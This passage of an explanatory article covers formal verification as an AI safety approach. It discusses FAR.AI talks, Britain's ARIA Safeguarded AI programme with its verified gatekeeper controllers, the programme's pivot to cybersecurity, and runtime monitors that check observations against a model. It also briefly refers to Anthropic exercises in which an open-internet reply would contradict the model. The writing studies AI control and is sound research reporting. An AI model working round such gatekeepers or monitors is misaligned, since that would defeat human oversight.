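Another approach is to verify the AI system's own program. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but thinks the approach could extend to more tasks. But addition has an exact mathematical definition, so the proof needed no model of the world. If a specification concerns what happens to people or machines, a verifier needs a world model even when it can read the program perfectly.

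The two talks also disagree about policy. *Provably Safe AI* argues that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a medicine without them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. It also argues that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

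### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified *gatekeeper*, a controller that checks what the AI does.

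The programme has since changed course, and in November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the method. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive without the programme's help. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed.

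Nora Ammann later succeeded him as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann reported in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million set aside for machine learning would instead go to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

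Cybersecurity is now the first area of application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second funding round for computer-controlled physical systems, although projects from the first round could finish. By December 2026, it was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. These projects test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

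ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats. The change also takes the programme into an area where the modelling objection is weaker, because software is a formal object and a model of it can be much closer to the real thing than a model of a cell or a society. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Historically, the effort of writing proofs has grown too quickly with system size to be practical for large systems, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

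Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models of epidemics and the climate, among others. For scientific models, she suggests the goal may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. In doing so, she concedes part of the critics' case, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

If proofs were easier to produce, the remaining assumptions would also matter more. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people will have to audit. Her plan includes runtime monitors that check whether new observations fit the model. In Anthropic's exercises, a reply from any computer on the open internet would have contradicted the model at once. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
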